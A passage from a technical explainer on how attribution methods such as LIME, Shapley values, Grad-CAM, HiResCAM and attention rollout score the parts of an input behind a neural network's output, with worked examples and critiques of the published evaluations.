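3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢz′ᵢ that makes Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible, using no more than a chosen number of parts.

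The coefficients wᵢ are the importance scores. A negative one counts against the label.

The result for the two dogs depends on step 3. If all four combinations have equal weight, each dog gets 0.4. If hiding one dog reduces a version's weight to a tenth and hiding both reduces it to a hundredth, each dog gets only 0.07, because the fit then relies mostly on versions in which the output didn't change. The user sets σ, and the finished picture doesn't show its value.

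Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's reliance on such words could not be seen from its accuracy alone, and the finding is easy to check against the training data.

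The paper also names two limits of the method. It can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image and no selection of superpixels can express it. A linear fit may also describe a model badly if the model is far from linear even near the input. Explaining a large collection of decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

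### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Game theory has a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used game theory to explain single predictions, with the input's features as the team. Start with everything hidden and reveal the parts one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in output at the moment it appears. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

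φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i: [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [F(S and i visible) − F(S visible)]

M is the number of parts, S is a set of parts already visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The two dogs can appear in two orders. If the left dog appears first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets a credit of 0.8, while the right dog adds nothing and gets 0. In the other order, the right dog gets 0.8 and the left dog gets 0. Each dog's average credit is therefore 0.4, half of the total effect. The words "superb" and "brilliant" also get 0.4 each.

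Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that among methods that give each part of the input one additive score, only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output with everything hidden. A part that is already missing must score zero. If the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other parts, that part's score must not fall.

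Exact calculation is out of reach for most images, since 50 superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut, Kernel SHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but replaces its distance weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of visible parts and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and a sample gives an estimate. The weights are largest for versions with almost everything visible or almost everything hidden.

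Halving the credit loses information, even though it seems fair. A label such as "dog sled" differs from the case of the two dogs because a network might need both the dogs and the sled. Its output might then be 0.9 when both are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Score for each of the two parts | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one part at a time | 0 | 0.8 |
| RISE | 0.9 (0.7) | 0.5 (0.3) |
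| LIME, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME, weights of a tenth and a hundredth | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A Shapley heatmap looks the same in both cases, and so does a RISE map once software has stretched it to the full range of colours. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, although its scores for the sled add up to twice the real effect. To find out whether a dog was necessary, a reader can also look at occlusion, or hide the dog and run the model.

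### What replaces the hidden part

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so hidden pixels have to be replaced with something. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) also mentions the patch's own average colour, and *GLIME* lists black and blurred versions among the common choices.

Few training photographs contain grey squares, so when a square covers part of an image, the output may respond to the square itself as well as to the missing content. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon even though the oval outline comes from the mask. Deleting words causes a similar problem because it can leave ungrammatical text, such as "The acting is and I cried at the end". The newsgroup classifier only registered which words occurred,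 so removing "Posting" did not cause this problem. A transformer also uses word order and may respond to the broken grammar.

Blurring avoids sharp false edges, but it may not remove enough information. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the coarse shapes that remain. The region then gets a low score even though the network normally uses it.

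A more principled answer is to average the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the visible parts of the input. Lundberg and Lee define their scores this way, and Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features agrees with the standard rules of probability. Because the exact average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximate it by drawing the hidden values without regard to the visible ones, or by inserting average values, which again produces unnatural images. Infilling, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, comes closer to the exact average.

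But infilling can put the hidden evidence back. If software hides a dog's head and leaves the body, the most plausible filling is another dog's head, so the output barely changes and the head scores close to zero. That score correctly measures what the head adds to the rest of the picture, but it misleads a viewer who wants to know whether the network uses heads. Plausible replacement words have the same effect. After "the acting is", a language model may replace "superb" with "great" or "wonderful", and the review is still positive.

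Some methods avoid the gap by training a separate model without the feature, so that no model receives damaged inputs. But the outputs then describe a family of models instead of the one that gave the answer, and training a model for every combination of superpixels is infeasible.

### The choice of regions

How the image is divided can change the explanation even if everything else stays the same. Suppose a superpixel algorithm splits the left dog in two, and either half is enough for the label. Three parts are now each sufficient on their own, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.27. The left dog's two halves total 0.53 and the right dog gets 0.27, although the network responds to both dogs equally.

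In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) focus on how to choose the regions. They argue that superpixels may split one structure or merge several, so they use shapes from the image itself. Their software goes through the brightness levels, collects the connected regions that are darker or brighter than each level, and fills any holes in them. The resulting shapes are nested, so a clock's hand can lie inside its face. Kernel SHAP then estimates a score for each shape from 1,024 versions of the image with parts masked in grey. Each pixel's colour in the heatmap shows the sum of the scores of all shapes that contain it.

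Each shape also gets a size and a geometric name, such as "circle" or "elongated", so software can write sentences like "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure." A separate classifier supplies the names. In a test on traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the software found and correctly named only 74 per cent. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that the method may work less well when a network relies on fine texture.

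The MorphoSHAP paper compared its shapes with superpixels in insertion tests, which restore the parts of an image in order of importance and track the class probability. On ImageNet the shapes scored 0.88 and the superpixels 0.74, with the same Shapley estimator and the same number of masked images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test restored MorphoSHAP's own shapes whole. The paper also varied the colour used to fill the hidden parts. The image's average colour did best in the insertion test, white did best in the corresponding deletion test, and black did worst in both. Each test used the same filling as the explanation it assessed, so these results can't show which filling gives the most accurate map.

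In their user study, 43 participants each worked through 20 images. They saw a heatmap next to an image with only the most important region visible, and chose the object from four classes or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for all methods. Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and the heatmaps from all four methods, and chose the one or two heatmaps they found clearest and most accurate.

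| Method | Named the object correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse map from a network's feature maps | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| ShapBPT, Shapley values for a tree of regions | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP, Shapley values for rectangular regions | 81.6% | not given |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, but participants answered "What is this object?" rather than predicting the model's output. A map that cuts out the object neatly would do well here even if the network had relied on the background. MorphoSHAP also didn't perform best on this task. Participants answered slightly faster with it, which the paper presents as a sign of lower mental load, but the difference was not significant according to the appendix. The large preference for MorphoSHAP is good evidence that people like heatmaps with whole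 shapes. Since participants already knew the correct label, this preference is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Scores for prompts to language models

The same methods can show which parts of a prompt led to an answer. But each run is expensive, and companies often sell access to a model's answers without the probabilities behind them. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score whole sentences using only the text of the answers. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, which gives some 33,000 combinations of sentences to keep or hide. They let LIME try up to 1,000 of these combinations per prompt, each requiring a call to the model.

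One method does most of the computation in advance. It collects a language model's answers with 20,000 calls and uses them to train a network to judge whether a prompt and an answer belong together. That network is then used to train a smaller one, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the answer. The interpreter needs no further calls to the language model, so after 20 prompts the method has used fewer calls in total than LIME.

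The interpreter explains a new prompt by estimating from past examples which sentences are likely to matter, without hiding any of them, so it may miss whatever is unusual about the prompt. One prompt asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ended with "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, the interpreter gave 0.82 of the importance to that closing instruction. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answer, gave it none when asked to score the sentences.

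Rezaee and colleagues also tested the selections by running the language model with only the chosen sentences and then without them. They measured how much better the model preserved the target sentence in the first case. On biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts, LIME reached a difference of 0.13 and the interpreter 0.11, while random selections scored −0.24. Leaving out one sentence at a time reached 0.12. This method takes only about 16 runs for a prompt of 15 sentences, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also has the two-dog problem, so if a prompt gives the same instruction twice, each copy may score zero.

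Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score single tokens and take the idea of plausible replacement to its limit. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position i is

Aᵢ = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown)]

To compute the denominator, the method puts each token in the model's vocabulary at position i in turn, calculates the probability of the original response each time, and averages these probabilities, weighting each by how well its token fits the rest of the prompt. The method uses no grey squares or missing words and has no settings to choose.

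Tokens that are easy to guess from context tend to score near zero, as with the dog's head. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. A small Llama model gave a garbled reply to a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model assigned a higher probability to an ending that would fit "Sentence". So Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", and the model gave a coherent answer with the correct year.

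The method needs a calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 20, that is a million versions of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements, but have not yet tested how much this would reduce accuracy. On six models and seven prompts, their scores did better than or about as well as those from LIME, occlusion and other methods in most tests of faithfulness. The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that most people use.

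## Class activation maps: coarse regions from inside the network

Class activation maps score the cells of a network's late feature maps, whereas gradient and removal methods score parts of the input. The class activation method then enlarges the grid of scores to cover the image.

Late feature maps respond to parts of objects but still have a grid layout, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. They also found that some pixel-level maps hardly depend on the class being explained. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both.

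### From the class score to a map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It works for networks with only two steps between the last feature maps and the class scores. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average activation, and a linear layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the products. The score for class c is

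S_c = Σₖ wₖ × [(1/Z) × Σᵢ Aₖ(i)]

Here Aₖ(i) is the activation of feature map k in cell i, Z is the number of cells, and wₖ is the weight of feature map k for class c. Zhou and colleagues leave out the usual constant term, which hardly affects accuracy. The formula contains only sums and products, so the order of the two sums can change:

S_c = (1/Z) × Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i)]

The expression in square brackets is the map's value for cell i. The class score is the average of these values, so CAM divides the whole score among the cells.

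Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, interprets this equation as describing a network that classifies each cell separately and then averages the results. Karjauv applied the final layer to single cells in five ImageNet classifiers. In about 94 per cent of the images, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object, although the networks were trained with only one label per image. In the ResNet-50 network, however, the correct class scored highest in only a third of the object's cells.

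Many networks in 2015 ended in several fully connected layers instead of pooling. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain, which raised VGGnet's classification error from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. The resulting map also describes the altered network, not the original.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the learned weights:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a target output, such as the raw score for "dog".
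2. Backpropagate from the target output to the last convolutional layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ ∂S_c / ∂Aₖ(i).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero: Grad-CAM_c(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i)).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

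Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes.

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell of feature map k. Averaging then changes nothing, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except that it scales the values by a constant and sets negative ones to zero. In other networks the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation.

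The target output can also be something other than a class score, such as an answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Finer-CAM, a variant that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. It would suit the question "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

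### The case for these maps

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.9 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and 7.5 seconds for Score-CAM, a variant that runs the network again for every feature map. Grad-CAM is also specific to the class. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, its map for "cat" marked only the cat, and its map for "dog" marked only the dog.

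The maps often highlight the object, too. In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues on 1,401 photographs, Grad-CAM's highest value lay inside a box around the object 89 per cent of the time. A random point would have landed inside the box about 44 per cent of the time, because the boxes covered that much of the image on average. Zhou and colleagues used CAM to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, with five guesses allowed per image. Their error was 37.1 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent of an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes.

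Grad-CAM passes common randomisation checks, which replace learned weights with random numbers and test whether the map changes. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final layer of a classifier for brain scans, the new Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.33 with the originals. For two variants, LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM, the correlations were 0.92 and 1.00, so their maps barely depended on how the network classified the scans.

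Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, then used Grad-CAM to find a fault in it. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent. This improvement supports their diagnosis of gender bias independently of the maps.

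Some of their other evidence is weaker. They compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps and found a rank correlation of 0.25, better than the 0.17 for guided backpropagation but still low. They also altered the photograph of the cat and the dog until the network classified it as an airliner with near certainty. Grad-CAM still marked the dog for "boxer", although the probability of that class had fallen from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness. But it also means a viewer can't tell from the map whether the network gave "boxer" a substantial probability or almost none.

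### 196 numbers under a smooth overlay

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14 by 14 cells, so a Grad-CAM map contains only 196 numbers, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software interpolates between them to colour about 50,000 pixels, which produces the soft outlines. A red region that ends exactly at the edge of a dog's ear is therefore not evidence that the network located that edge.

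GoogLeNet has even fewer cells, 7 by 7, so each covers a square 32 pixels wide. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of its late layers to get 14 by 14 cells and retrained it, its error in locating objects fell from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent, although it became slightly worse at classifying images.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate how many cells an object covers by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells. A ball that takes up 1 per cent of a photograph covers about two cells of a 14 by 14 grid and half a cell of a 7 by 7 grid. They argue that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction, because a smaller one may fall between the centres of the cells, and the enlarged map can peak only at a centre. In their scans of pituitary tumours, the tumour covered 0.9 cells on average, and Grad-CAM's highest value fell inside it in only 1.3 per cent of scans.

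Positions on the map are also less certain than they look. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so a cell in a late layer responds to a much larger area of the image than its own square, but the colour marks only that square.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM can colour cells that the network doesn't use, because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, the top activation is 2, the bottom activation is 3, and the class score equals the top activation. The gradient is 1 for the top cell and 0 for the bottom cell, so Grad-CAM weights the whole map by the average, 0.5, and colours the bottom cell even though it doesn't affect the score.

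| | Top cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient of the class score | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient | 1 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM: activation × the cell's own gradient | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks the bottom cell more strongly, although changing that cell would not affect the score. Its map would be correct for a network whose score is the average of the two cells.

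Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose the method in the last row. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

HiResCAM_c(i) = Σₖ Aₖ(i) × ∂S_c / ∂Aₖ(i)

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Draelos and Carin prove that it marks exactly the cells that raise the class score if a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, because the network then adds up these same products to get the score. Their proof doesn't cover networks with more layers at the end.

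People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps made from the same network and asked which highlight was more focused on the named object. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8 against 29.1 per cent. Both results favour Grad-CAM on plausibility, but HiResCAM is provably correct for the kind of network used.

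### Colour in a zone that the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a trained network. They took VGG16, removed its last pooling step, permanently set to zero all weights leading from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the next layer, and then trained the network on ImageNet. They traced which pixels could still affect the output and found that the bottom 54 rows, or 24 per cent of the image, could not. The five remaining rows of cells make up 36 per cent of the grid but depend on 76 per cent of the image.

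The network was still reasonably accurate. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of the validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the cut. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. These images have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other. They cropped these pictures so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

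The unseen zone's share of a map is the square root of the sum of the squared scores in that zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The correct share is zero. A map with the same nonzero score everywhere would get 49 per cent because of the square root, although the zone covers 24 per cent of the map.

| Method | What sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient of each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
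| Score-CAM | Output for the image masked by the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in output without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the mask that gives the highest output | 32.7% | 32.0% |
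| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The network applies the same filters to the whole image, so the lower animal activates the same feature maps as the upper one. Each feature map has a single weight, so the heatmap colours both animals. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients but still colour the unseen zone, which suggests that the single weight causes this rather than the gradient. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the target output, does no better than a uniform map.

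HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the disconnected cells are zero. But its maps are blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent has no influence on the output. The strip in between can change the output but is blank because the cells that respond to it are higher up in the grid.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive in the unused half of a small network, wherever the image isn't blank. The theorem covers only networks with random, untrained weights and a single linear layer at the end. The weighted sum for a cell is then as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. This gives little reason to expect the same result after training, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem.

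Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes trouble in networks like VGG16, or when a user takes the map from an earlier layer, but not at the last feature maps of a ResNet. Global average pooling follows those maps, so every cell counts equally, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree apart from negative values.

### Separate weights for separate locations

Recent variants keep a weight for each location but are designed to produce tidier maps than HiResCAM. SVD-Fusion CAM (Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues) arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, while HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to split the table into simple patterns, ordered by size, and keeps only the largest one to three. It then multiplies the activations by the resulting weights cell by cell and merges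 the maps from two layers, one with a finer grid than the other. This takes only 3 per cent longer than Grad-CAM.

| Highest value inside the marked region | 859 brain scans with tumours | 1,401 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 94.7% |

With one layer, the method does about as well as HiResCAM on this measure. The large gain on tumours comes from adding the finer grid, but a finer grid alone isn't enough. Merging two layers with a single weight per feature map made the result for brain scans slightly worse.

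These figures measure localisation, but a classifier may rely on something outside the marked region. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that this happens with gliomas, tumours with indistinct edges, because the surrounding tissue also changes. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, also discards much of the gradient information, since the largest pattern accounts for only 30 to 35 per cent of the gradients' squared total. HiResCAM had slightly better averages than SVD-Fusion CAM in deletion and insertion tests on photographs. SVD-Fusion CAM is therefore better at locating small objects, but probably no more faithful.

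*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) presents ADAPT-CAM, another variant with separate weights. It weights the feature maps using first and second derivatives, combines them with the positive gradients at each location, and blurs the final map.

### Patches in place of cells

Software can also apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, although they have no convolutional feature maps. Their image patches have a known order, so the software can arrange the patch tokens in a grid, such as 14 by 14 for 196 tokens. It then treats each dimension of the embeddings as a feature map, so embeddings of 768 numbers give 768 maps. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which gathers information for the final classification. The software leaves this token out of the grid because it has no place in the image.

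Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers. Most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer layer that could supply the values for the heatmap, including the embeddings before attention, the attention weights and the layer's output. Each choice gives the heatmap a different meaning, so readers can't tell what the colours measure from the label "Grad-CAM" alone. Wall and colleagues also stress that displaying tokens in a grid doesn't show that the model keeps information about each part of the image in the matching token.

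Karjauv found that in two networks with attention layers, Swin and MaxViT, the object's class scored highest in at least one background cell in 89 and 90 per cent of images. When Karjauv covered the object, these figures fell to 36 and 38 per cent. In three convolutional networks they fell less, from between 35 and 55 per cent to between 25 and 35 per cent. Much of the evidence in Swin's and MaxViT's background cells must therefore have come from the object, probably through attention. A heatmap may highlight the lawn around a dog because those cells contain information about the dog, even if the network made no use of the grass.

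## Attention maps and tracing generated answers to image patches and words

A transformer uses attention to move information between parts of an input, and it computes a weight for each transfer. Software can display these attention weights without gradients, masks or extra runs of the model. The weights are never negative and add up to one for each token that receives information. They are shares in a single step of the computation, though they are easily mistaken for shares in the answer. A token with a large weight may add nothing to the answer.

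### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer turns each token's embedding into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies its query by every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Softmax turns these sums into attention weights, which the layer uses to average the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = A × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. Each row of A contains the attention weights for one receiving token. Several attention heads compute attention in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The layer then adds the result to each token's existing vector, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

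Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value (0, 0) and a weight of 0.1 to a token with value (10, 0). The average is

0.9 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (1, 0)

An attention map would colour the 0.9 token nine times as strongly as the other token, although the whole result comes from the other. The 0.9 token reduces the result, which the map doesn't show. Without that token, softmax would give the other token a weight of 1 and the result would be (10, 0).

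*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds that attention weights leave out the rest of the model, including the feed-forward networks, where other researchers have found stored factual knowledge. The weights are also the same for every target output.

### Rollout: combining the layers

If the last layer gives a large weight to the position of "acting", what it picks up there may have come from "superb", because earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore multiply the weights through the layers, a method they call attention rollout:

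R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1)

A_L holds the attention weights in layer L, averaged over the heads, and R_L estimates how much of each input token has reached each position. R₀ is the identity matrix I because each position initially contains only its own token. In the formula, I also represents the residual connection, which keeps each token's existing values and adds the attention output to them. Rollout assumes that the existing values and the attention output contribute equally.

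In a two-layer example, "acting" attends only to "superb" in layer 1, and the class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to "acting", so the raw map for that layer shows only "acting". Under rollout, the position of "acting" is half "acting" and half "superb" after layer 1. Half of the class token's content in layer 2 comes from that position and half from the class token itself, so "acting" and "superb" each get 0.25 and the class token gets 0.5.

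Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measured how much the correct answer's probability changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention scores. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. This is good evidence that rollout improves on raw attention in a small model with a simple task. On a larger model that classifies film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

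Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a single layer would still give 0.45 to the token with weight 0.9 and value zero. Abnar and Zuidema also warn of a bias toward early tokens in language models that generate text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first words of a prompt receive attention from every later position. Researchers still use the method, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that words such as "influence" describe only what rollout calculates, not how the transformer's internal numbers develop.

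### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started a dispute over attention maps with experiments on an older kind of text model. A recurrent network reads the words in order and produces a summary at each one, and a single attention layer then averages the summaries. Each word thus has exactly one weight, with no layers to combine. Their argument runs:

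1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance.
2. If they explain it, different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. Neither holds consistently in trained networks.

Therefore attention weights do not reliably explain predictions.

Jain and Wallace compared how attention and gradients rank words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.44 for film reviews, but only 0.07 or 0.21, depending on the predicted class, for posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the averages rose to about 0.67 for the reviews and at least 0.75 for the posts. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the recurrent network's summary at each word also contains information about neighbouring words.

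Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept these measurements. The low correlation with gradients is weak evidence against attention, because sensitivity and contribution can rank words in opposite orders and both rankings can be correct. The comparison with leaving out one word at a time is stronger evidence, and its correlation for film reviews was 0.34. Many viewers assume that removing a strongly coloured word would change the answer, but attention is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a word.

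The second premise caused more disagreement. In a negative film review, the network gave most of its attention to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They conclude that presenting "waste" as the reason for the output is misleading.

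Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one. For example, a network reading the review "A superb cast and a brilliant script" might base its answer entirely on "superb". It would give the same answer if someone moved the attention to "brilliant", but the original weights would still correctly show which word it had used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, although training had fitted the weights and the rest of the network to each other. A fair comparison would use a complete network that makes the same predictions with different attention. They trained such networks. On film reviews, one had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The average distance between the two networks' attention weights was 0.41, out of a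 maximum of 0.69. The weights could therefore change a lot without affecting the predictions, though not as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

When they forced the attention weights to be equal for all words, the F1 score for the baseball and hockey posts hardly changed, falling from 0.942 to 0.934. That network barely needs attention, so its weights are a poor test case for either side of the dispute. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with weights from a trained rival. The original weights evidently pick out words informative about the label. This doesn't prove that the original network relied on those words, because a list of emotional adjectives might help the simpler network too.

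Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should caution anyone who wants one true explanation of a prediction from attention. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and an attention map is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts which laws apply to a case, cites both papers. It still uses attention scores as explanations, but tests them by removing the sentences with the highest scores.

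### Adding gradients and values

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient fixes two faults. The gradient depends on the target output, so the outputs "positive" and "negative" get different maps. The gradient is also zero for a token with a zero value vector, because increasing that token's weight, with the others held fixed, adds nothing to the average. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a finding by Serrano and Smith that this product is better than attention alone at predicting which words matter.

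*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) extends the idea to many layers by combining attention with gradients and relevance scores. A later version uses only attention and gradients. It replaces the attention matrix in rollout with

average over heads of max(0, A × ∂F/∂A)

where F is the target output and the multiplication is cell by cell. The maximum removes negative products, so a word that counts against the label, such as "drags" in a positive review, can't show up as counterevidence.

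AttnLRP keeps the sign. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, with new rules for attention. For the product of weights and values, it gives half the relevance to the weights and half to the values:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ)

Here j is the receiving token, i the sending token, and p one of the numbers in the value vector. A zero value vector makes this zero, whatever the weight. A further rule passes relevance back through softmax, to the sums xᵢ from which it computed the weights of one receiving token:

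R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ))

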